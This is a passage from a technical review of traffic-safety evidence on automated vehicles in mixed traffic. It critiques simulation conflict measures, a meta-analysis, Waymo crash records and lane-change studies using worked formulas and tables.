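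The usual program for finding conflicts is the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), which the Federal Highway Administration developed. It reads a file listing every simulated vehicle's position and speed at each time step. At each step it projects the vehicles forward at their current speeds and registers a conflict if two would overlap within the TTC limit. It then follows the pair, records the lowest TTC and the other measures, and sorts the conflict by type, such as rear-end or lane-change.

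The default limits are 1.5 seconds for TTC and 5 seconds for PET. In dense highway traffic, the PET limit excludes very little because most vehicles follow one or two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The number of conflicts therefore depends mainly on the TTC limit.

### From conflicts to crashes

The number of crashes equals the number of conflicts multiplied by the chance that a conflict ends in a crash. A simulation estimates only the number of conflicts. If automation also changes that chance, conflicts and crashes may change by different amounts or in opposite directions.

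A report on the method for the U.S. Department of Transportation concluded that event-based measures such as TTC were the most promising way to compare the relative safety of road designs, which is a narrower task than predicting crashes. The report also listed what a validation would have to show, including that sites with many simulated conflicts also have many conflicts when observers count them on the road.

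The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) compared simulated conflicts with crash records at 83 intersections with traffic lights. Intersections with more simulated conflicts tended to have more crashes, but conflicts accounted for only about 41% of the variation in crashes, and traffic volume was a better predictor. The test did not cover highways or traffic that mixes automated vehicles with human drivers.

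Simulations also leave out perception failures, such as those that led Waymo's cars into closed lanes. A fall in simulated conflicts is therefore evidence that vehicles keep better gaps and speeds, assuming their sensors and software work.

### Limits for faster reactions

Engineers chose the 1.5-second limit with human drivers in mind. Whether it suits an automated vehicle depends on how hard the vehicle has to brake once it has reacted. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed,

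braking needed = closing speed / (2 · (TTC − reaction time))

The table uses a closing speed of 8 m/s. Even on a dry road, most cars can't brake much harder than about 9 m/s².

| Following vehicle | TTC (s) | Reaction time (s) | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1.5 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Fast automated vehicle | 1.5 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Fast automated vehicle | 0.75 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| Slower automated vehicle | 0.75 | 0.5 | 16.0 |

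An automated vehicle that reacts in 0.2 seconds faces about the same risk at a TTC of 0.75 seconds as a human driver does at 1.5 seconds. A lower TTC threshold is reasonable for that vehicle, but one that takes half a second to react would crash at a TTC of 0.75 seconds. Ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) took 0.8 to 2.5 seconds to respond in the road tests described earlier, so even a threshold of 1.5 seconds is too low for many of those cars.

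Researchers have not settled on a time-to-collision (TTC) limit for counting conflicts. *Studying traffic safety during the transition period between manual driving and autonomous driving* (Miqdady, de Oña and colleagues, 2023) lists studies that used 1.5 seconds for every vehicle and others that used 1.0, 0.75 or 0.5 seconds for automated ones. A lower limit can reduce the number of conflicts counted even if no one drives differently. If the lowest TTCs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.5 seconds, cutting the limit to 0.75 seconds halves the count. If very close calls are rarer than moderately close ones, the same cut removes more than half.

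### The pooled evidence

The widest summary of conflict studies is *Advancing safety through connected and autonomous vehicles* (Taheri and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into weighted averages. It covers about 350 results from 49 studies published between 2015 and 2024, including 16 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Xiao and colleagues (2021). For each share of automated vehicles, Taheri and colleagues calculated the percentage by which conflicts fell compared with traffic that had none.

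| Share | Fall in conflicts, corrected for missing studies | Fall in conflicts, outliers also removed | Xiao and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| 30% | 18.5% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 17.7% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 60% | 21.4% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| 70% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 31.0% |
| 80% | 33.8% | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| 90% | 49.0% | 39.4% | 43.4% |

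Taheri and colleagues found that a power function described the final values best. With the share p written as a fraction, those values lie close to

fall in conflicts (%) ≈ 47 · p^1.5

On this curve, doubling the share of automated vehicles multiplies the reduction in conflicts by about 2.8. Raising the share from 0% to 10% removes about 1.5% of conflicts, and raising it from 80% to 90% removes another 6.5%. If each automated vehicle reduced conflicts by the same amount regardless of what it followed, the exponent would be 1. If only automated vehicles following other automated vehicles reduced conflicts, it would be 2. A mixture of the two might produce an exponent of 1.5.

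The R² of 0.99 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It means that the curve passes close to nine averages, not that it predicts the result of any one study. Depending on the share of automated vehicles, between 27% and 84% of the variation among results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Traffic conditions alone can make a large difference. In one study that Taheri and colleagues cite, the same technology at a 50% share cut crashes by 34.9% at peak times and 48.5% at other times.

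Taheri and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis, recalculating the averages with one study left out at a time, and some of the averages proved fragile. At a 30% share, dropping a single study of freeway merging, in which conflicts fell by 88.7%, lowered the average reduction from 18.5% to 8.0%. They argue that this study describes one local situation under idealised conditions. That is reasonable for a road network as a whole, but many highway conflicts happen in merging areas, so the omission matters more for highways.

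The adjustment at 90% is harder to follow. Removing a study that reported a 45% fall lowered the average reduction from 49% to 39.4%, although removing a below-average value should raise the average. The drop must come from changes in the weights or in the correction for missing studies, which the researchers ran again after the removal.

The weights have a problem of their own. Studies with a small standard error count for more, and Taheri and colleagues calculated that error as

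standard error = √( F · (1 − F) / (n − 1) )

where F is the fall in conflicts as a fraction and n is the number of simulation runs. This formula is meant for proportions, such as the fraction of patients who recover. It makes the error depend on the result itself. With ten runs each, a study that finds a 45% fall has an error of 16.6 percentage points and one that finds a 97% fall has an error of 5.7, however much the runs actually varied. If conflicts rose by 30%, F is −0.3 and the formula asks for the square root of a negative number. It is unclear how results of that kind entered the averages.

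The formula may also have exaggerated the signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish favourable results. Statistical tests for this bias check for a link between the size of a result and its standard error. The formula creates such a link by itself when most results are below 50%, because the error then grows with F, but the link largely disappears when results lie on both sides of 50%. Taheri and colleagues found strong signs of bias at shares from 10% to 60% and little sign of it at 70% to 90%, which is roughly the pattern the formula would produce even if journals published everything. Their correction adds imaginary studies to balance the results, so it may have lowered some averages too far.

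A different bias may have raised the averages. The database search required the phrase "safety improve", "safety enhance" or "safety increase", which favours papers that report a benefit.

Taheri and colleagues also pooled all automation levels from 1 to 5, and combined intersections with motorways. Their averages can't separate ACC from driverless vehicles, or the effect of automation from that of radio links, and the team calls for work that does. The finding that high shares of automated vehicles reduce conflicts is credible, because most of the simulations agree on it. At shares of 10% or 20%, the average effect is so small that individual studies can easily find an increase in conflicts.

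### Why conflicts can rise before they fall

Conflicts can rise and then fall as the automated share p grows because the mix of following pairs changes. As in the headway model, when vehicles are in random order, automated vehicles behind human drivers make up p(1 − p) of all pairs, and human drivers behind automated vehicles make up the same fraction. Each fraction peaks at 25%, when the share is 50%. If these mixed pairs are unusually risky, conflicts increase as the pairs become more common.

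Let r_HH be the conflict rate of a human driver behind another human driver, r_AH that of an automated vehicle behind a human driver, r_HA that of a human driver behind an automated vehicle, and r_AA that of an automated vehicle behind another. Total conflicts are then proportional to

r_HH·(1 − p)² + (r_AH + r_HA)·p(1 − p) + r_AA·p²

Conflicts rise with the first automated vehicles if

r_AH + r_HA > 2·r_HH

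In other words, the two kinds of mixed pair must on average be riskier than a pair of human drivers. The table sets conflicts in all-human traffic to 100 and the conflict rate for pairs of automated vehicles to one fifth of the rate for pairs of human drivers. Human drivers have the same conflict rate whatever they follow. In the third column, automated vehicles following a human driver have twice the human conflict rate, and in the last column the two rates are equal.

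| Share | Automated behind human (% of pairs) | Conflicts, risky mixed pairs | Conflicts, ordinary mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 9 | 108 | 99 |
| 30% | 21 | 114 | 93 |
| 50% | 25 | 105 | 80 |
| 70% | 21 | 82 | 61 |
| 90% | 9 | 44 | 35 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 20 |

With risky mixed pairs, conflicts peak at an automated share of about 28% and don't return to the level with no automated vehicles until about 56%. The peak comes before 50% because safer pairs of automated vehicles are replacing pairs of human drivers. With ordinary mixed pairs, this rise and fall doesn't occur. Automated vehicles could therefore look harmful or helpful at a 30% share, depending on how well they follow human drivers.

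*Assessing Traffic-Flow Safety at Various Levels of Autonomous-Vehicle Market Penetration* (Shin, Cho and colleagues, 2024), a simulation study from Seoul, modelled 640 metres of the US-101 freeway in California. In the simulation, conflicts increased as the share of automated vehicles rose to 30% and decreased from 40% upwards. The paper suggests reserving two lanes for automated vehicles until their share reaches 30% and mixing the traffic after that.

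Shin and colleagues assumed that automated vehicles can avoid dangerous situations. That would explain why conflicts fall once these vehicles outnumber conventional ones, but not why conflicts rose with the first 30%. The vehicles' settings may have contributed to the rise. In replies to the paper's reviewers, Shin and colleagues say that they simulated Level 4 and 5 vehicles and set to zero four parameters that represent human variability. One of these is the extra distance a driver allows to open up before closing in again. When a reviewer asked for a sensitivity analysis, they left it to future research. They therefore found the position of the peak for only one short road and one set of assumptions.

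Other simulations have found different relationships between the share of automated vehicles and the number of conflicts. Guériau and Dusparic, whose work Miqdady and colleagues review, found 30% more conflicts at low shares and 50% to 80% fewer at high ones, and concluded that congestion mattered more than the share. Genders and Razavi found nearly the reverse around roadworks, where connected vehicles with low-level automation reduced conflicts at shares below 40% but made the network less safe at high shares.

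### When cooperative cruise control loses its partner

Mixed pairs may be risky because a vehicle with cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) falls back to ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) when it follows a human driver. Vehicles in this fallback mode are most common when automated vehicles make up 50% of traffic.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Collision Risk in Mixed Traffic Flow*, simulated this at Tongji University, using the same 640 metres of US-101. Vehicles with CACC kept a time gap of 0.6 seconds, and those that had fallen back to ACC kept 1.1 seconds. Human drivers followed the IDM with a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a reaction delay and a braking limit of 2.8 m/s².

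Under the study's ACC equation, vehicles brake gently at first. Suppose a vehicle at 20 m/s is 20 metres behind one at 12 m/s. It must brake at 1.6 m/s² or more to avoid a collision. The ACC vehicle starts braking at only about 1.5 m/s² and brakes harder as the gap shrinks, while a simulated human driver who has noticed the danger brakes at the full 2.8 m/s². The ACC vehicle's shorter gap and weaker initial braking make it more likely to record a low TTC.

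Zhang and colleagues report that collision risk rose by an average of 15% when automated vehicles made up 40% to 60% of traffic. They measured risk with a new index that combines short gaps and speed differences, both along the lane and across it. They treat values above 0.49 as dangerous because 0.49 corresponds to a time to collision of about 2 seconds. They also found that lane changes were riskiest when the new follower in the target lane was an automated vehicle that had fallen back to adaptive cruise control.

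The paper's formula for risk across the whole traffic stream appears to contain an error. It gives the proportion of time steps in which an indicator is below its limit. This is correct for TTC, where low values are dangerous, but the new index indicates danger when it is high, so the formula as printed gives the proportion of safe time steps.

The researchers may not have applied the formula as printed. When they lengthened reaction times from 0 to 3 seconds, the index rose by more than 90% and TTC fell by more than 77%. Both changes make sense if the figures are averages of the indicators themselves. Under the printed formula, the TTC figure would have risen, because more time steps would have fallen below the limit.

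Even with the direction settled, the evidence for a peak at 40% to 60% is thin. Zhang and colleagues say that a straight line, which has no peak, describes the relation between the share and their index well. Each of the other three measures they tested fluctuated most at a different share (40%, 50% or 60%). The paper also doesn't give the baseline for the 15% increase. The loss of radio contact behind human drivers does peak at 50%, but this study doesn't establish how much risk it adds.

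### A steady fall on a Spanish motorway

Miqdady and colleagues, at the University of Granada, found no peak in conflicts at intermediate shares of automated vehicles. They simulated 20 kilometres of the three-lane GR-30 motorway, with 16 access points, during a free-flowing mid-morning hour. They ran each of nine vehicle mixtures 15 times and gave the automated vehicles a cautious driving style.

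| Human drivers | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 3 and 4 | Conflicts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 3,251 | – |
| 75% | 20% | 5% | 2,637 | −18.9% |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 1,675 | −48.5% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 1,137 | −65.0% |
| 20% | 45% | 35% | 899 | −72.3% |
| 5% | 40% | 55% | 648 | −80.1% |
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 398 | −87.7% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% (a quarter Level 3) | 199 | −93.9% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% (all Level 4) | 192 | −94.1% |

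Some of the improvement comes from the time-to-collision (TTC) limit below which an encounter counts as a conflict. The study used 1.5 seconds when the following vehicle had a human driver or was at Level 1 or 2, and 0.75 seconds when it was at Level 3 or 4. It reports that highly automated vehicles were the follower in far fewer conflicts than their numbers would suggest. The lower limit partly guarantees that result, because it excludes encounters between 0.75 and 1.5 seconds that would count as conflicts for other vehicles.

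The limit can't explain the whole decline in conflicts, though. Human drivers faced the same 1.5-second limit in every mixture, so their conflicts can be compared. Combining the totals with the paper's breakdown by follower shows that conflicts per human driver fell by about 12% when people made up 75% of traffic, 36% when they made up half, and 56% when they made up a fifth. In this simulation, automated vehicles made traffic safer for the remaining human drivers too.

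That benefit depends on how the researchers assumed automated vehicles would behave. They banned imprudent lane changes for Levels 3 and 4, had those vehicles cooperate to create gaps, and gave them shorter reaction times. Speeds also varied less between vehicles at the higher automated shares. In every mixture, 90% to 95% of conflicts were rear-end, so smoother following had a large effect on the total. The study covers only free-flowing traffic, where mixed pairs have more room, so it provides little evidence about crowded on-ramps.

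Papadoulis and colleagues also found that conflicts fell steadily on a simulated motorway as the share of automated vehicles rose, and they applied the 1.5-second limit to every vehicle. Conflicts fell by 12% to 47% at a share of 25%, by 50% to 80% at a share of 50%, and by 90% to 94% at full automation. In the short weaving section described earlier, conflicts fell by 94% at a share of 95%. But El-Hansali and colleagues found only 8.6% fewer conflicts on a six-lane freeway when automated vehicles replaced all the human drivers. No mixed pairs remain at full automation, so the range from 8.6% to 94% must come from differences in the vehicles' settings, the roads and the traffic.

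### Crash records from real roads

Driverless taxis have now driven far enough for their actual crashes to be compared with those of human drivers. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American car insurers, published an independent comparison titled *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a person at the wheel between 2021 and 2024 in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

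The main difficulty was deciding what counts as a crash. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas around half of all crashes between human drivers go unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' vehicles, 22% met that standard. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes while driverless, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Compared with human drivers, their crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but the sample was small.

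In its own comparison, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The company has an interest in the result, but it releases the underlying data, and the IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes using a different method and an earlier period.

These figures apply mainly to city streets. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and almost half of the injury crashes its cars avoided were collisions between vehicles at intersections, which freeways don't have. The types that also occur on highways improved less:

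| Injury crashes between vehicles | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Sideways | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) separates the front-to-rear crashes in the IIHS data by whether the Waymo hit another vehicle or was hit from behind. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often.

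Relative to a rate of 1 for human drivers behind each other, the rate is 0.09 for a Waymo behind a human driver and 0.60 for a human driver behind a Waymo. Under the condition for a rise in conflicts, these two rates would have to add up to more than 2 for rear-end crashes to increase as the first automated vehicles arrive, and they add up to only 0.69. For this kind of vehicle on city streets, there is no sign of the risky mixed pairs that produce a hump in conflicts. The calculation can't be applied to highways, where speeds are higher and cars seldom stop, or to other kinds of automation. IIHS points out that Level 2 systems carry different risks, because supervising them is monotonous and many drivers trust them too much.

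The records don't measure how collision risk changes as the share of automated vehicles rises. Over the period covered by the IIHS study, human drivers drove about 222 billion miles in the same places, so Waymo's share of the miles was roughly 0.02%, and almost every vehicle its cars met had a human driver. The records also miss indirect effects, such as a crash between two human drivers in a queue that a cautious automated vehicle helped create.

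Measuring the effect of the share of automated vehicles directly would require crash counts for whole roads as automation spreads, along with the distance each kind of vehicle travels there. At present only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage, and it does so voluntarily. The choice of measure also affects the result. Waymo notes that people injured per mile its fleet drives would appear to fall as the fleet grew, even if each car crashed just as often, because more of the crashes would involve two of its cars and the same injuries would be spread over the miles of both.

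## Collisions and near-collisions in lane changes

Crashes related to merging and lane changing involved about 556,000 vehicles in the United States in 2023, injured about 80,000 people and killed 838, according to federal figures cited in *PALCAS* (Ibork, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Lane changes can also lead to rear-end collisions, because a car that cuts in leaves the car behind it with a suddenly shorter gap. The gap typically halves, according to *Comparative Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Strategies at Highway Merges* (Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

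A driverless vehicle changes lanes and makes room for others that do, whereas ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) only makes room.

### Four steps of a lane change

Traffic engineers call a lane change mandatory when the lane ends or an exit is near, and discretionary when the driver wants a better lane. Before the car changes lanes, the danger is mostly in its current lane, where a driver looking over his shoulder may hit the car ahead. A mandatory change adds pressure, because a driver who reaches the end of an acceleration lane must stop or take whatever gap is there.

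The driver then judges the gaps to the vehicles that will be ahead and behind in the target lane. Overlooking a car in the blind spot, or underestimating how fast it is approaching, can cause a collision. The driver behind can also cause one by speeding up to close the gap after the other driver has committed to the lane change. On a road with three or more lanes in one direction, two drivers may also pick the same gap from opposite sides.

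Changing lanes takes several seconds, and traffic can change in that time. A careful driver keeps checking and turns back if the car behind in the new lane isn't making room. Turning back is also risky, because the car behind in the old lane may already have closed the gap.

In the last step, the new follower has to slow down until the gap is safe again. If the driver who changed lanes left enough room, a collision at this step comes from the follower braking too late or too gently. If the follower brakes very hard, the next vehicle back may run into it.

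### Braking at once and braking late

Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) moves in 15 metres ahead of a follower travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The gap closes at 5 m/s. If the car that moved in holds its speed, the least braking that avoids contact is

braking needed = (closing speed)² / (2 · gap left)

Every second of delay uses up five metres of the gap:

| Delay before braking (s) | Gap left (m) | Braking needed (m/s²) |
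|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| 1.8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 2.75 | 1.25 | 10.0 |

When a vehicle cuts in, a follower that responds immediately needs to do little more than ease off the accelerator. If it responds after 2.5 seconds, it must make an emergency stop, and after 2.75 seconds even good brakes on a dry road can't prevent a collision. The driver who cut in can also remove the danger by accelerating at 0.8 m/s² until the two vehicles' speeds match.

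A delay of 2.5 seconds is realistic for some automated systems. If a lane change lasts five seconds, the centre of the car crosses the line after about 2.5 seconds, and a system that ignores vehicles outside its own lane may not react until then. For a car 1.8 metres wide changing between 3.5-metre lanes along a smooth path, the nearest corner crosses the line after about 1.8 seconds. A system that reacted to the corner instead of the centre would need less than half the braking.

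Human drivers usually respond to a cut-in before the other car enters their lane. *Analysis of discretionary lane-changing behaviors of autonomous vehicles based on real-world data* (Wen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) cites recordings of drivers in Shanghai in which those being cut in on had done most of their braking by that point. A turn signal, a drift towards the line or a ramp that is about to end can warn a driver that a cut-in is coming.

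### Early and late responses at an on-ramp

Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues tested how much this timing matters. They simulated a 7.3-kilometre two-lane highway with an on-ramp and a 300-metre acceleration lane. The ramp supplied either 250 or 750 vehicles per hour. Automated vehicles made up 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% or 90% of the traffic on the main road, and the researchers ran ten half-hour simulations of each combination.

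The automated vehicles relied on their own sensors, with no radio link, and controlled only their speed. The researchers compared two versions:

- The late version responded to a cut-in only once the centre of the other vehicle had crossed the line.
- The early version responded as soon as the lane change began. It also watched the ramp, predicted when a vehicle there would reach the acceleration lane, and adjusted its speed beforehand to leave a gap.

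The simulated human drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), noticed every cut-in as it began, and made room for vehicles in the acceleration lane. They were more attentive than many real drivers, so the study probably exaggerates how much worse the late version is than a human driver. The comparison between the two automated versions doesn't depend on this assumption.

Most traffic simulators treat a lane change as instantaneous or as a fixed sideways movement that doesn't respond to other vehicles once it has begun. In this simulation, drivers changing lanes kept checking whether the vehicle behind them in the new lane would have to brake too hard, and returned to their old lane if so. Aborted lane changes therefore serve as a measure of close calls that a standard simulation would miss.

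With the late version, aborted lane changes rose steadily as the share of automated vehicles increased. On the busy ramp there were about 30 at a share of 50%, or roughly one for every 12 or 13 cars from the ramp in half an hour. The quiet ramp had at most six, at a share of 90%. With the early version, aborted changes averaged less than one per run at every share on both ramps.

The late version also made drivers change lanes nearer the end of the acceleration lane and begin the change at a lower speed. Drivers who found no opening carried on, slowed down and sometimes queued at the end of the ramp. They then had to enter fast traffic from a low speed, which widens the speed difference between them and the vehicle behind. A vehicle that fails to make room can therefore make the next cut-in more dangerous too.

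The researchers measured risk throughout each lane change by combining the chance of a collision within the next three seconds with the energy it would release. With the late version, the risk peaked about halfway through the lane change, just before the automated vehicle began to respond, and the peak rose with the share of automated vehicles. With the early version, the risk stayed very low throughout.

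Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues conclude that the harm from late responses becomes marked above a share of 10%. The next share they tested was 30%, so the harm could have become marked anywhere between 10% and 30%. They chose 10% because it was roughly the share of vehicles with such systems in Europe at the time.

The results for conflicts were less clear. The researchers counted a conflict whenever the post-encroachment time fell below 0.5 seconds. Conflicts rose with the share of automated vehicles in both versions, although the early version had fewer. The researchers attribute the rise to the automated vehicles adjusting their speed more gently than the simulated human drivers, so that they passed the same point sooner after the car that had moved in.

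Post-encroachment time does not account for closing speed. A car following ten metres behind another at 25 m/s reaches each point 0.4 seconds later and counts as a conflict, even if the two speeds match. That gap is uncomfortably short, but much less urgent than the same gap with a speed difference of 5 m/s. The rise in conflicts with early responses is therefore a reason to check how firmly the system brakes, but it is weaker evidence that collisions would increase.

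A further test supports this reading. The researchers gave every vehicle the same car-following model, the IDM, so that only the timing of the response differed:

| Vehicles per hour on the ramp | Aborted changes, late → early | Conflicts, late → early |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 23 → 0 | 62.2 → 3.7 |
| 750 | 149 → 0 | 411.3 → 6.3 |
| 750, no lane changes on the main road | 90 → 0 | 358 → 0 |

Early responses removed nearly all conflicts when combined with the firmer braking of the IDM. In the main experiment, all-human traffic on the busy ramp had 25 conflicts, and the early version raised that number, probably because of its gentle control law. The count can exceed the number of entering cars because the researchers measured each lane change against up to four neighbours.

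A longer acceleration lane helped when automated vehicles responded late. When they made up 50% of traffic, extending the lane from 300 to 500 metres cut aborted lane changes from 30 to 10. For automated vehicles that responded early, extending the sensors' range from 200 to 300 metres made hardly any difference. For this problem, recognising a lane change at its start matters more than a longer sensor range.

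The result is limited because the automated vehicles never changed lanes. Drivers on a real highway often move to the next lane to let someone in, but at a share of 90%, few vehicles in the simulation could do so. The experiment also excludes collisions caused by automated vehicles changing lanes. The result applies mainly to ACC, including simpler systems that track only vehicles in their own lane, although a driver using ACC can still change lanes or take over braking.

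### How Waymo's cars change lanes

In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) extracted 7,636 lane changes from Waymo's published recordings of its automated vehicles in traffic with human drivers. All were at average speeds below 90 km/h. For each lane change, they had the paths of the vehicle that changed lanes, the vehicle behind it in the new lane and the vehicle ahead.

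A clustering program sorted the vehicles in each role into two groups. Lane changers in the group labeled cooperative took 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 in the other group, and they crossed the line at a shallower angle and accelerated less. New followers in the cooperative group slowed by about 5 m/s, while the others sped up by 1.5 m/s.

Waymo's cars were cooperative more often than human drivers in both roles, by 69% to 58% when changing lanes and by 33% to 26% as the new follower. The counts for each pairing show how people treated Waymo's cars in return:

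| Lane changer | New follower | Lane changes | Gentle change | Follower slowed | Abrupt change and follower did not slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 5,397 | 57% | 25% | 34% |
| Human | Waymo | 1,706 | 61% | 33% | 31% |
| Waymo | Human | 533 | 69% | 32% | 24% |

Human followers slowed for 32% of Waymo's lane changes and for 25% of other drivers'. The most worrying combination, an abrupt lane change in front of a follower that didn't slow, was rarest when a Waymo changed lanes (last column). People may have given an unfamiliar vehicle more room, but Waymo's cars may also have changed lanes where slowing was easier.

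The new followers described as "cooperative" may not all have been cooperating. Their hardest braking averaged 3.0 m/s². A follower that brakes this firmly may be opening a gap or avoiding a collision after a bad cut-in, and the clustering cannot distinguish the two. Some may also have been approaching a queue. Gentle lane changes are easier to interpret because a shallow angle and a slow crossing give everyone more time.

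Chung and colleagues also simulated repeated lane changes at automated shares of 20%, 50% and 80%, and cooperation increased at all three. In the simulation, vehicles copy more successful neighbours of their own kind, and automated vehicles treat each other exactly as they treat human drivers. Real driverless cars change their behaviour when a company updates the software, so the simulation is a weak basis for predicting the effect of a rising automated share. The researchers present the whole study as a method rather than a set of conclusions because they are unsure how accurate the recordings are.

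Wen and colleagues selected a smaller set from the same source by watching the clips. They compared 180 discretionary lane changes by Waymo's cars with 178 by human drivers, all on city streets. Both groups' lane changes took about six and a half seconds. Waymo's cars left a longer gap to the vehicle ahead in the new lane, averaging 1.7 seconds compared with 1.5 for human drivers. Both groups left a gap of about 1.6 seconds to the vehicle behind.

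A Waymo's lane change disturbed the new follower slightly less than a human driver's did. The follower's speed varied 19% less and it swerved less, but its acceleration varied about as much. *Exploring Discretionary Lane-changing Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles Using the Waymo Open Dataset*, a conference paper by Wen, Huang and colleagues on the same events, reports that the follower's speed changed by more than 20% in 43% of Waymo's lane changes and 50% of human ones. With about 180 events of each kind, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

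Wen and colleagues also estimated crash risk. For each lane change, they took the moment when the two vehicles came closest in time, fitted a statistical curve to these near misses, and extended it to the point where the vehicles would collide. They estimated the risk per lane change at 0.010 for Waymo's cars and 0.020 for human drivers. They describe Waymo's risk as significantly lower, but the 95% intervals (0.001 to 0.039 for Waymo and 0.003 to 0.078 for human drivers) overlap too much for the data to establish a difference.

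The absolute figures are also far too high. A person who changed lanes ten times a day at a crash risk of 0.020 per lane change would crash about every five days. Extending a curve based on a few hundred uneventful lane changes to estimate the risk of a rare crash magnifies any error in the curve's shape. The crash records described earlier, which show far fewer sideways crashes for Waymo's cars, are better evidence.

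None of these recordings contains a lane change involving two automated vehicles. The studies also covered only completed lane changes, so they omit attempts that failed because someone refused to make room. Those attempts would be the natural comparison with the aborted changes at the simulated on-ramp. Wen and colleagues found only 40 discretionary lane changes by Waymo's cars on highways and left them out. The evidence that driverless cars change lanes carefully is therefore reasonably good for city streets where they make up a very small share of traffic, but limited for highways.

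### Leaving room for the worst case

A driverless vehicle can avoid risky lane changes by refusing any gap that might become dangerous. One way to set the limit is to assume that the vehicle in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. If both vehicles can brake equally hard, the gap needed behind the lane changer is roughly

gap = follower's speed × reaction time + (follower's speed² − lane changer's speed²) / (2 · maximum braking)

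In the earlier example, with speeds of 30 and 25 m/s and maximum braking of 8 m/s², a follower that reacts in one second needs a gap of 47 metres, and even one that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs 23 metres. The 15-metre gap is too short for either, although a prompt follower would have needed to brake at only 0.8 m/s² if nothing unexpected happened.

Gaps that long are rare in busy traffic. At 2,000 vehicles per hour and 100 km/h, the average gap between vehicles is about 45 metres. A car entering at 82 km/h would need 44 metres behind it for a human follower with a one-second reaction time, plus five metres for its own length, so it wouldn't fit. It would fit if it matched the speed of the traffic before moving over, so safety depends heavily on the length of the acceleration lane and a clear run along it.

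Ioannou and Monteiro (2022), in *Highway Safety and Traffic Flow Analysis of Mixed traffic*, a report for the U.S. Department of Transportation, studied the drawbacks of cautious lane changes. During a lane change, their automated vehicles kept a safe distance from the vehicles ahead in both the old and new lanes. The researchers could let a vehicle accept some risk, defined by how severe a worst-case collision would be and how long the vehicle was exposed to that danger.

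In Ioannou and Monteiro's simulations, automated vehicles without radio could reduce traffic flow if they accepted no risk. To match the flow of human drivers, they had to accept small risks. People routinely take such risks when they squeeze into a short gap and let it lengthen a few seconds later. Ioannou and Monteiro argue that manufacturers can't design vehicles to take such obvious risks, because they would be liable for the result.

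Judging each gap better can ease this trade-off without radio communication. *Risk-based merging decisions for autonomous vehicles* reports simulations in which an automated vehicle decided when to merge by estimating the risk of a conflict. The non-automated vehicle behind it in the new lane braked less abruptly than under rules based on a minimum or safe gap. One vehicle merging this way can have this effect whatever the share of automated vehicles.

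In Ioannou and Monteiro's simulations, vehicles with radio could be efficient without accepting any risk. A vehicle that needed to change lanes requested a gap by radio, and the vehicle that would end up behind it began to drive as if the other were already in its lane, so the full gap was open before the first vehicle crossed the line. In mixed traffic, automated vehicles with and without radio still drove safely, but they significantly improved the safety of the whole highway only when they made up a large share of traffic.

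### Where communication helps

Gains from better driving and from communication should grow differently with the share p of automated vehicles. If these vehicles are in random order and change lanes as often as people do, at least one of the two main vehicles in a lane change is automated in a fraction 1 − (1 − p)² of cases, and both are automated in a fraction p².

| Share of automated vehicles | At least one automated | Both automated |
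|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 1% |
| 30% | 51% | 9% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 96% | 64% |

An automated vehicle that changes lanes gently or makes room early can help in any lane change it takes part in. A radio request helps only if the other vehicle can receive it and respond. If 10% of vehicles are automated, radio between them could affect about one lane change in a hundred.

Two automated vehicles without a common plan can also get in each other's way. Zheng, Yan and Wu (2024), in *Multi-agent Path Finding for Mixed Autonomy Traffic Coordination*, simulated a 460-metre highway section with a merging zone, with 40% to 80% of vehicles automated. In one version, a central program planned the paths of all automated vehicles together. In another, each automated vehicle searched for its own path using the same set of manoeuvres and treated every other vehicle as a moving obstacle.

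In this simulation, separate planning led to more collisions than joint planning in every setting, and its collision rate grew quickly with the share of automated vehicles. The researchers attribute this to conflicts between two automated vehicles, which the separate planner cannot resolve. Such encounters become four times as common when the share doubles from 40% to 80%, as the last table shows.

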